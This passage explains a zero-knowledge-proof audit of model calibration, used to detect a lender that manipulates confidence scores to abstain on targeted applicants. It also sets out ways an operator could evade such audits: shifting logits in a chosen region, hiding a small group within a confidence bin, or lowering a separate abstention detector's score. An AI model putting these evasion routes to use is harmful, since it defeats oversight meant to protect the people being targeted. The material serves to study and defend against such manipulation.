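An auditor could test calibration on reference cases with known answers, but a dishonest lender could run a different model for the audit or invent the scores. It may also have a legitimate reason to keep its model secret. Rabanser and colleagues solve this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure by which one party convinces another that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The audit has three steps:

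1. The lender commits to its model, which fixes the weights without disclosing them.
2. It runs the model on the auditor's reference cases and proves that every output came from the committed weights.
3. It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and proves that the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin is below a public limit.

The auditor learns only whether the model passed. The audit needs both the cryptography and the calibration check. Rabanser and colleagues prove that someone can always build a network that shifts the logits in a chosen region and matches the original everywhere else. The lender could therefore prove that it ran its declared model even if that model's confidence had been manipulated.

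The check works only if the reference data include enough of the targeted people, and detection got worse as the researchers removed those people from the data. The method assumes that the operator has already calibrated the model. A failed check is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove abuse, since many models are badly calibrated without any manipulation.

A calibration check can also miss a small targeted group when many people in the same confidence bin have cases that really are uncertain. Suppose the model assigns 20 targeted applicants a confidence of 0.6 but is right about 94% of them. If the bin also contains ten other people, and the model is right about 60% of those, accuracy in the bin is 83% and the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.23. With 300 others, the gap is only 0.02. An auditor could expose the difference by checking calibration separately within each group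 that might be a target, provided they think of the right groups.

The proof takes more time and communication for larger models. On a laptop, the proof for the loan model took 0.42 seconds and 2.8 MB of communication per reference case, so 1,000 cases would take about seven minutes. For the ResNet-50 that estimated ages, the researchers put the figures at 333 seconds and 1.27 GB per photograph, so 1,000 photographs would take almost four days.

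Passing the audit shows how the committed model treats the reference cases. The lender would also have to prove, against the same commitment, that this model handled a real application. The audit must also cover whichever score triggers abstention. If that score comes from a separate detector, the lender could lower it for the people it wants to avoid, leave a well-calibrated classifier unchanged, and still pass an audit of the classifier alone.
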